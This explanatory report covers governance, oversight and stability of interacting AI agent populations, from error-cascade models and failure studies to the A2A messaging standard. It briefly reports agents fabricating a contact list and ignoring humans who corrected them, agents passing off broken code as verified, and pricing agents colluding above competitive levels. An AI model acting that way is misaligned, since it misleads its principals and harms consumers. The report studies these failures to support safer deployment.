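# Communication standards, governance rules and monitoring for populations of AI agents

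## AI agents that affect one another, and who can govern them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and adjust prices. An agent normally acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that authorised it and is accountable for what it does. Now that many principals run agents, those agents increasingly exchange messages, edit the same documents and react to the same prices. A set of agents that can affect one another is a population of agents, whether or not anyone designed them as one system.

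Governing a population of AI agents requires standards for what the agents communicate, rules for what they may do, and ways to monitor the whole population and stop it. A single organisation can provide all of these only while every agent belongs to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) traces where a single organisation's control ends and who could act beyond that point. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote it as part of work for the Australian government.

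### Agents, links and the medium between them

An agent differs from a single prompt, or a fixed script that calls a language model, because of the repeating loop. Besides the model, an agent needs two layers of software. The harness runs the loop by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back in, and it can pause for human approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. One specification can run as many instances, each with its own working context, so a firm that has approved a single design may be running two hundred agents.

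Two agents are linked when one's behaviour can depend on the other's, most obviously through a direct message but also through a shared file. The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment that gives agents from several companies their own computers, persistent memory and a shared workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 model made up a 93-person contact list. When o3 asked for the list, an agent running Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Anyone monitoring only the agents' messages would have missed how the error kept spreading.

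Markets link agents even more loosely. When a seller's agent cuts a price, it changes the input of every rival pricing agent and every shopping agent comparing offers, even though it sent them no message.

All these links need a medium, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. It can be a network, a communication protocol, a file system, a marketplace or a public registry of tools. Developers can build services on top of it, such as identity registries, shared logs and payment systems. Whoever runs the medium can often see and limit traffic that no individual agent's owner can. Agents are also starting to write parts of the medium. In research cited by Reid and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute examined tools that developers publish for agents to use and found signs of AI authorship in 6% of them in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

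### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Because the measure applies to interactions, a firm can tightly control twenty internal agents but have almost no control over what happens when one of them contacts a stranger's agent on the web.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, has trialled agents that detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. An organisation in this position sets each agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium through which the agents interact, so it can impose a rule on all of them or shut them all down without anyone else's agreement. Governance is still singular if the organisation buys the model from an outside vendor, because Reid and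 colleagues count the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

Federated governance covers several organisations under a shared framework. For example, Amazon governs a marketplace where major retailers run pricing systems, from vendors such as Revionics, that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. A retailer can instruct, log and stop its own agent, but it cannot inspect a rival's, and it depends on Amazon to notice patterns across many sellers. The framework includes contractual terms on obligations, liability and disputes, and technical components such as common message formats and shared identity systems. A mediating company may set the terms, as Amazon does, or the participants may agree them among themselves. Federated governance can also apply to two divisions of one business that have separate authority.

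In several of the deployments that Reid and colleagues place in this tier, the agents still deal with people rather than other agents. For now, Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers on Walmart's behalf, and most of the freight carriers that bargain with HappyRobot's agents are also human. These cases show that agents can handle one side of an agent-to-agent negotiation.

In open environments, no central authority binds the parties. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, can check in to flights and use customer-service systems on the open web without a preset list of approved counterparties. Many of them also meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, cites more than 770,000 registered agents there, about 12% of which were active during the period researchers analysed. The researchers also found that agents took on specialised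 roles but succeeded in only 6.7% of their attempts at cooperative tasks. Ruan argues more broadly that existing governance frameworks suit pipelines that engineers design inside a company but fall short where agents find each other through open registries.

A company that sends an agent into this tier governs that agent and very little else. It can restrict the agent to a few tools and a narrow task, and treat every counterparty as possibly hostile. Or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards and shared infrastructure, which is called polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate side by side. Reid and colleagues judge most of the infrastructure for this second approach immature.

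They also hold that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, whatever its technical capability, though their warning about customer service qualifies this. A company may build a support agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance. Once a customer sends their own agent to the chat, the system contains an agent that the company does not control and did not decide to include.

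### Four practices under strain

Attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation become especially difficult as agents interact. Attribution assigns responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal, including when it hands work to another agent. Oversight keeps agent activity visible and understandable enough for the responsible humans to intervene. Evaluation establishes whether the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, both before deployment and throughout their use.

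On the analysis of Reid and colleagues, a deploying organisation's reach narrows in each practice:

| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Can log the full chain of actions | Logs its own part; needs shared identities and records to join the parts | Can identify its own agents; cannot make others identify theirs |
| Authorisation | Grants and revokes every permission | Limits its own agents; cannot reverse a cross-border commitment alone | Limits its own agents; no party can enforce a general shutdown |
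| Oversight | Can observe everything, if reviewers keep up | Needs the framework to monitor patterns across organisations | No platform sits between all the participants to monitor them |
| Evaluation | Can test the whole system in a sandbox | Needs joint tests, or must simulate the other agents | Tests against assumed adversaries in a setting that keeps changing |

"Cross-border" here means between organisations. When a procurement agent agrees a purchase, the seller starts moving stock and arranging deliveries, and the buyer can undo that only with the seller's cooperation or through a dispute process or a court.

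Even the first column describes only what an organisation could do with the right equipment. For example, a firm that lets several agents share one service account may own every log and still be unable to tell which agent acted, or for whom.

### Why separate checks fall short

Testing each agent thoroughly before connecting it would not prevent all of these problems, because some faults arise only when one agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues give an invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that lacks a departure airport and a cabin class. The booking agent assumes, as is usually correct, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Each agent's behaviour is reasonable on its own, but the handover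 omitted details that the booking agent needed.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of agents inside one organisation, made the general point that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. Some failures arise only when agents interact, and others start as one agent's mistake and grow as it passes from agent to agent. The number of interactions to check also rises faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred, not counting effects that need three agents or several rounds of interaction.

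Agents often fail to check what they receive from other agents. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) classified messages in several multi-agent designs and found that reasoning and answers each appeared in more than 95% of responses in most configurations. Criticism and verification of earlier responses appeared in up to half of responses where the design made agents debate, and in under 5% elsewhere. Adding a second agent therefore does not by itself ensure that the first agent's work is checked. The percentages come from research systems working on set tasks, so they may not carry over to a company's claims department.

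Single-agent testing still matters, since a more reliable agent introduces fewer errors for others to pass on. But an organisation also has to test the agents together, in the configuration it intends to deploy, over many rounds. This is expensive because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat each run. The agents and the links between them may also change after the tests end.

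### What carries over from human organisations

Organisations have long managed imperfect workers, and some of their methods work well for AI agents too. They can give each agent only the permissions its task requires, and separate duties so that the agent that proposes a payment cannot also approve it. They can keep audit trails, run background checks on suppliers, and make a named person answerable for each agent and the business process it carries out.

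Separation of duties needs more care with AI agents than with people, though. It relies on the second party having some chance of catching the first one's mistake. Two instances of one specification share flaws, so a flaw that misleads the proposer may mislead the approver too. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent of this in a workforce of employees who think independently.

The penalties that deter people work poorly on AI agents. Dismissal and personal liability influence people who have a career and savings to lose. An agent's identity may last only as long as its task, and an operator can start an identical instance right after shutting the first one down. To change behaviour, a penalty must therefore reach the principal or take some form other than the threat of dismissal.

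Escalating every consequential action to a person fails because agents act faster than people can review. Suppose fifty agents each take one such action a minute, and a reviewer needs two minutes to judge one properly. The agents produce 3,000 decisions an hour and the reviewer clears 30, so full review would take a hundred people working without a break. In practice, reviewers under that load start approving by reflex. Reid and colleagues conclude that automatic limits have to take over much of the work, with people reviewing only actions that are irreversible, novel or costly.

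### Deployment in 2026

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare at the firms they consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. These firms mostly ran internal assistants whose output a person or a program could check, or tightly restricted agents that dealt with customers. Customer-facing systems with several stages often had only one agent active at a time, which passed the complete context to the next. Coding was the exception, as commercial coding agents start worker agents and give them sub-tasks to carry out in parallel.

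That exception is growing. Anthropic reported, in an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool Claude Code, that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Agents in general are spreading too, at least in large companies. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

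These surveys count agents, however, and a company can run hundreds that never affect one another. There is less evidence on connected agents. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three-quarters of enterprise leaders reported adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority had it in meaningful production, and multi-agent systems at scale were rarer still. Among the more than 500 technical leaders in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for processes spanning several teams. Anthropic sells the technology, and a single agent can handle a process that spans several teams, so the 16% figure probably overstates how many firms had linked agents across departments.

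The most detailed study of how firms build these systems is now a year old. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and studied 20 cases in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the surveyed systems, 92.5% mainly served people and about 8% served other software. About 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the sequence of work in advance, and the one team that allowed unconstrained exploration kept it inside a sandbox. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the teams had chosen these limits deliberately, giving up capability for control.

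Confidence has not risen steadily with adoption either. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% let some changes go live on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Some of such a large drop in one month may reflect a change in who answered the survey.

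Populations can still form without any firm planning one. Colleagues' assistants already interact through shared calendars, documents and codebases. Consumers, who don't need a risk committee's approval, are sending agents to companies' service desks and shops. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an AI agent to buy things for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets the merchant and the card issuer recognise that an agent made the purchase. But an agent that arrives through an ordinary chat window does not have to identify itself.

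## How a population of agents stays stable or fails

Every agent in a population makes mistakes. Whether the population keeps working depends largely on what other agents do with the mistakes they read.

### What stability means

In the simplest sense, a population is stable if errors die out. For example, one agent misreads an invoice, another notices, and the mistake goes no further. In the AI Village, by contrast, an invented contact list kept several agents busy for four days.

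Stability can also mean that no harmful pattern keeps itself going. For example, two support agents may pass the same ticket back and forth while each follows its instructions correctly. There is no error to catch, and the loop continues until something outside it intervenes.

A third sense of stability is recovery from shocks, such as an outage, a sudden price fall or an update to the underlying model. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a network's capacity to detect, absorb and correct deviations through its own communication. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it proposes quantities that an operator could measure, including the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour and the time an error takes to reach half the agents, which is roughly how long a human has to step in.

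Dense links between agents help them correct each other quickly, but spread errors just as quickly. Cutting links slows both, so a designer who does this to contain errors may leave the population slower to recover from shocks.

A population can be stable without being healthy. Members of a cartel, for example, can keep prices high for years, even as their costs change. Bisconti and colleagues point to market simulations in which separately aligned agents settled on prices above the competitive level. A healthy population has to be stable in a state that serves the agents' principals without harming everyone else. A monitor that checks only for sudden swings would miss a stable cartel.

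### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share an objective but fail to act together. In conflict, their objectives differ but overlap, and they reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Conflict in this broad sense includes agents draining a shared budget as well as open disputes. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as when they are sellers in a market.

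Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two driving agents. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. A vision model described each scene to both. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised agent did what it was trained to do, so testing either one on its own country's roads would probably have revealed no fault.

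Better models should reduce this kind of failure, since agents that communicate well can agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' objectives differ from the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

The report also lists seven risk factors that can produce any of these failures:

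- information asymmetries, where private knowledge leads to misunderstanding, deception or failed bargains
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their links changes the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures, where training, or users' choices about which agents to keep, favour undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops
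- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises and so miss deals that would benefit both sides
- emergent agency, where harmless components together acquire goals or abilities that none has alone
- multi-agent security, where links between agents create new weaknesses for attackers to use.

The factors often combine. Hammond and colleagues treat the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices, as a case of both network effects and destabilising dynamics.

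### The cascade threshold

An error can spread through a population even when every agent has good intentions and the same goal. A simple calculation shows when it will. Suppose that a faulty message from one agent goes to *k* others. Checks catch a share *d* of these copies, and an agent that receives an uncaught copy accepts it with probability *a* and then sends it on to *k* more agents. On average, each affected agent then affects

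*R* = *k* · *a* · (1 − *d*)

others. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number, for infections. The expected number of newly affected agents is *R* after one step, *R*² after two, and so on. If *R* is below 1, these terms shrink and their sum, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is above 1, they grow.

If *k* = 4, *a* = 0.4 and checks catch half the faulty messages, then *R* = 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and an average error affects five agents in all. If checks catch only 30%, *R* = 4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.12. Each step then reaches 12% more new agents than the one before, and the twentieth step reaches almost ten.

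The tipping point in this example is *d* = 37.5%, and damage rises steeply as *d* falls toward it. At *d* = 40%, *R* is still below 1, at 0.96, but the average error affects 25 agents instead of five. A modest decline in the quality of checking can therefore do a lot of harm while the population is still technically stable.

If the four recipients respond independently, about 73% of errors die out by chance even at *R* = 1.12, because the first few agents reject them. An operator could watch several errors die out and wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

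The formula makes four simplifying assumptions. It assumes that each message reaches agents who have not seen the error before. In a small team, the agents will soon have seen it, so growth must level off. The formula treats all agents as equally connected, although a coordinator may write to everyone and a worker only to the coordinator. It assumes that checks catch a fixed share of errors, but a check is likely to miss an error that a similar check has already missed. It also assumes that each agent passes on an error only once, whereas a false entry in a shared file misleads every reader until somebody deletes it.

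Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, relax some of these assumptions. In their model, every agent that holds an error exposes its readers again in each round. An exposure converts a reader with probability *β*, and an affected agent drops the error with probability *δ*. While few agents are affected, the error grows if

*β* · *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *A* is a table of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), measures how strongly influence feeds back through the network. If every agent reads *k* others, *ρ*(*A*) is *k*.

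This condition is much harder to meet. In the safe example above, a message had a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 probability of going uncaught and being accepted, so *β* = 0.2 and *β* · *k* = 0.8. That was safe when each agent passed an error on once. When agents repeat the error every round, more than 80% of the affected agents must drop it each round to stop it growing. Xie and colleagues fitted much lower drop rates to their own experiments. Across four network layouts, *δ* was between zero and 2.5% a round, while *β* ranged from 0.37 to 0.92.

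In a strict one-way chain of agents, nothing feeds back, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the network formula predicts no amplification. But an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

### An error planted in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far one mistake would spread in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They gave the entry agent a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, including in set-ups where some agents were assigned to reviewing or quality assurance. The researchers had placed the notice in the entry agent's instructions, which gave it more authority than an ordinary mistake, so these results are closer to a worst case than to an average one.

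How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks where a central agent directs the workers, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A central agent can therefore limit the spread of its workers' mistakes, but its own mistakes spread unfiltered. If only some outputs can be checked, it is sensible to include the central agent's.

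Xie and colleagues call the end state false consensus when the share of agents holding the error passes a set level and stays there for several rounds, so that the population is stable but wrong. Late correction also leaves more contaminated work to redo. An intervention at step 2 came after an average of one round of such work, and an intervention at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. These figures don't measure how hard the agents are to persuade.

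Xie and colleagues also built a layer that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote the message. The layer prevented the final spread of the error in at least 89% of runs and left the links between agents unchanged.

### Why teams of agents fail to correct mistakes

Planting an error shows how a mistake spreads, but not which mistakes agents make unprompted. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven frameworks doing programming, mathematics and general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 failure modes. A language model then used this list to label failures in the full collection.

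The 14 modes fall into three groups. Problems of system design made up about 44% of the failures, most often because agents repeated steps (15.7%) or did not recognise that a task was finished (12.4%). Misalignment between agents made up about 32%. In one case, a phone agent did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and their repeated login attempts failed. The remaining failures, about 24%, were in verification. One team of agents produced a chess program that passed review because its code compiled, but it broke when someone tried to play.

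Small design changes helped, even with the same model. In one framework, giving the agents clearer roles and the chief executive agent the final say raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a step that checked the result against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%, but success rates remained low. Cemri and colleagues also doubt that common message formats would have prevented the misalignment, because these agents already shared a framework and communicated in ordinary language. The agents were poor at estimating what information the other agent needed.

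Most of these runs used GPT-4o or models of similar age, so the failure rates are out of date. The categories are less dated, but common failures are not necessarily damaging. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition, the most frequent failure on the original list, appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so it is a weak predictor of failure. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. The same gap appeared, at higher rates, with two other models.

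In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found much the same in debates, where several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. They ran 7,300 tasks and studied the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, which is unsurprising because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition not recovered.

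Annotators who did not know the outcomes also found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but the agents responded differently. They agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

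Problems often began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Individual reasoning errors then became less common, and consensus problems more common. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors fell, but larger teams more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. Access to documents helped far more. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. In the cascade formula, a new source of evidence raises *d*, while another agent reading the same messages may only raise *k*.

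Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them small, so today's best models may recover more often. The labels may also be unreliable, because language models did most of the labelling in both large studies. Cemri and colleagues and Pitre and colleagues each checked the labels against human judgments and found good agreement, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that model judges given identical inputs could disagree about why a run had failed. The broad pattern that weak correction separates failure from success is more reliable than the exact share of any one failure mode.

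### How much the architecture matters

Designers can choose which agents talk to each other, and one widely quoted set of results suggests that this choice makes a very large difference. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. It tested 260 configurations across six sets of tasks and nine models, and gave every design the same tools and the same total budget of text to generate.

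| Design | Error factor from traces | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, outputs simply combined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator plus links between peers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The first column of numbers is Kim and colleagues' estimate, based on the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compared how often each design failed at its task, the ratio to a single agent was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table are consistent with this, since independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once the researchers controlled for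 other features of coordination, they found no statistically significant effect of the error factor on performance.

The independent agents behind the 17.2 figure never exchanged messages, so it is not evidence of contagion either. Their errors reached the final output because the program that combined their work didn't compare or reject any of it. The result supports putting a check between the agents and the output, which is a narrower conclusion than "central control is safer".

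The type of task mattered more than the architecture. On financial analysis, where agents can research separate parts of a question at once, a central orchestrator outperformed the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Part of that loss came from the fixed budget, because text used for messages left less for reasoning.

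Letting agents talk to one another as well as to an orchestrator raised the rate of coordination faults, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and stop helping once its success rate reaches about 45%. Models have improved since the researchers tested GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so a single agent probably now exceeds that rate on more tasks. Firms will still run several agents for other reasons, such as speed or separate permissions, but they should not assume that the extra agents improve accuracy.

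### Conventions that nobody chose

Populations can also settle into patterns that contain no error. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game in groups of 24. Each turn, a program paired two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Agents could see only their own last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

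With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 converged about as quickly. Once a convention had formed, the group kept it indefinitely. The rewards depended only on matching the current partner, so no agent had set out to create a convention.

Some letters won more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler version with two letters. Agents that matched their partner in the first game almost always repeated their choice, and those that failed to match almost always switched. A bias had appeared by the third game. Given two mirror-image histories, agents chose M 84.8% of the time after one but Q only 45.1% of the time after the other. The bias did not appear in agents with empty memories, so the kind of test a developer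 might run before deployment would miss it.

The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. Below a critical number of these committed agents, the group ended up using a mix of both letters, but above it everyone switched. The critical number varied with the model and the letter, and groups more readily abandoned conventions that rarely arose by themselves. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. This is a risk for operators, because a convention can withstand steady pressure with no sign of giving way completely, then flip when a few more agents join the other side.

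Critics objected that the models may have been repeating what they had read about such games in training. They also called it trivial that agents stick with a word that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rule for remembering words is a standard part of the game, and that the objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The dispute matters most for predicting how agents will behave in other tasks, since a pattern recalled from training might not appear in an unfamiliar one. Operators need to manage convergence on an unplanned convention whatever its source.

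A larger limitation is that agents in the naming game had no stake in which letter became the convention. Agents that handle payments for different principals have reasons to resist a convention that costs their side money, and the game cannot show how strong that resistance would be.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is a population outside the laboratory. The activity rate that Ruan cites implies roughly 92,000 active agents, far more than in any of these experiments. These agents have specialised roles but do poorly on cooperative tasks, which suggests that a population can acquire visible structure long before it can coordinate. Owners can also tell their agents what to post, so some of that structure may have come from people. Estimating how fast an error would spread would require data on how many agents read a typical post and how many then act on it, as well as a count of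 accounts.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model can also fail together without exchanging any messages, because the same weights and training give them the same flaws. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents persuade one another to accept an error.

Extra copies of an agent give less protection than they seem to. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 10% of faulty claims, and three copies vote. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly approves only 2.8% of faulty claims. But if half of each copy's errors come from a shared flaw, so that 5% of faulty claims fool all of them, the majority wrongly approves about 5.8%, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5%.

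Shared flaws also make cascades more likely. A mistake that seemed reasonable to the agent that wrote it will probably seem reasonable to a copy that reads it, so *a* goes up and *d* goes down. When a vendor updates a model, every agent that runs on it can change on the same day.

A shared flaw and a cascade can look the same from the outside, because in both cases many agents make the same mistake within a short time. Cutting the links between agents will stop a cascade but will not fix a flaw that every agent already has. The order of events can help distinguish them. In a cascade, each affected agent has first read something from another affected agent, while a shared flaw can appear at the same time in agents that have never been in contact.

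There is little evidence that mixing models remedies the flaws that copies of one model share. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built on one model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, which is consistent with shared blind spots. However, they compared types of failure and did not directly measure how often copies are wrong on the same cases. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Mixed teams with a central orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Among debating peers, mixing raised scores by two points, mostly because of the stronger model.

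Mixing models can also replace one kind of failure with another. The mixed teams that Pitre and colleagues studied had more communication failures than the uniform ones, and the two driving agents blocked emergency vehicles because their training differed. A firm that combines models to avoid shared flaws therefore has to test them together for conflicting conventions.

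## Message standards: what agents can say and what it commits them to

Agents from different developers need shared conventions before they can give each other tasks. A message standard is a published specification of how agents find each other and of the form, order and meaning of their messages. Today's standards cover form and order in detail, but mostly leave the models that read the messages to interpret their meaning. One example is a simple purchase, in which a manufacturer's buying agent tries to order 500 units of a part from a supplier whose agent it has never dealt with.

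### One order in A2A

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard in April 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the standard treats the other agent as opaque. A buyer's agent, for example, cannot see the model, memory, tools or plan of a supplier's agent. It sees a public description of that agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through.

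The buyer's agent first fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a file of labelled fields published at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, skills, accepted formats and login requirements, and lists its addresses in order of preference. The buyer's agent uses the first address whose technical format it supports. The field definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* call skills "largely a descriptive concept", so a listed skill such as "takes orders for industrial parts" is not a guarantee.

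The buyer's agent then sends a message. It has an identifier, a field showing which side sent it, and one or more parts that hold text, a file, a link or structured data. One part might be the sentence "Please supply 500 units of part 7731 to our Leeds warehouse." If a request is trivial, the supplier's agent can answer with a single message. Otherwise it opens a task:

| What the supplier's agent does | Task state |
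|---|---|
| Acknowledges the request | Submitted |
| Checks stock and prices | Working |
| Asks which delivery date the buyer needs | Input required |
| Resumes after the buyer's agent replies | Working |
| Attaches an order confirmation | Completed |

The confirmation is an artifact, A2A's term for whatever a task produces. A task can also pause because the supplier needs proof of authorisation, or end as failed, cancelled or rejected. The ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose condition is unknown.

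By default, the buyer's agent waits on an open call until the task ends or pauses. That works for a five-second stock check, but not when a supplier needs 20 minutes to consult three warehouses. For longer tasks, the buyer's agent can ask for an immediate reply and check back at intervals, keep a stream open, or give the supplier an address for notifications. Ghumare warns that notifications may arrive twice, so a buyer that pays whenever it receives "completed" could pay twice for one order.

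Likewise, a completed task means only that the supplier's agent has finished working on the request. The 500 units may still be in the warehouse. A2A returns an error if the buyer's agent tries to cancel a completed task. A2A does not define orders, so to cancel the order itself, the buyer's agent has to open a new task and explain what it wants in its own words.

### Tools, agents and the other standards

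The supplier's agent receives messages at its A2A address, but it also has to look up stock and book a delivery. It would probably do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers an agent tools to call, data to read and prepared prompts. For example, the agent might call a stock-checking tool with a part number and get back a quantity, without any negotiation.

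*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Protocols for tools mainly cover structured calls and access to resources, while protocols for agents have to support negotiation, delegation and exchanges over several turns. A supplier could still skip A2A and offer buyers an ordering tool through MCP. This would be simpler and easier to test, but a buyer whose request did not fit the tool's fields would have no agent to negotiate with.

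Three other standards come up often. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) had message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, and merged into A2A in August 2025. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) routes messages between agents without a central registry, using identifiers that no single authority issues. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards body Ecma International published in 2025, is a lightweight format for natural-language messages between agents. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) groups NLIP with A2A and MCP as protocols that standardise a message's envelope but not its meaning.

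### Why a mixed fleet misreads messages

Even the envelope can cause trouble. Version 1.0 of A2A is incompatible with version 0.3 in ways that the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide sets out. Several of them affect the order for 500 units:

| Element | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's address | One `url` field on the card | Entries in a `supportedInterfaces` list |
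| Type of content in a part | A label called `kind` | The name of the field that holds the content |
| State of a finished task | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
| Command to send a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |

If the buyer wrote its own program to read version 0.3 messages, the program waits for the word `completed` and does not recognise the new name, so it may keep checking long after the confirmation is ready. It may also skip the part that holds the quantity if it relies on the `kind` label to find structured data.

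Official software kits prevent most of these errors. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports tests of all six pairings of an old or new client with an old server, a new server, and a new server in compatibility mode. Only an old client calling a new server without compatibility mode failed. It could not find the `url` field in the Agent Card, so it stopped before sending a message. This kind of failure is inconvenient but safer than a misread quantity. The test agent only returned a greeting, so the results show that a short text gets through but do not cover structured orders, files or long tasks.

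Compatibility mode is off by default, so an operator has to turn it on in the server and list both versions on the card. Platforms that keep their own copy of the card, as Google's Gemini Enterprise does, then need an updated copy. A new client must also include its version number in every request, because a server treats a request without one as version 0.3.

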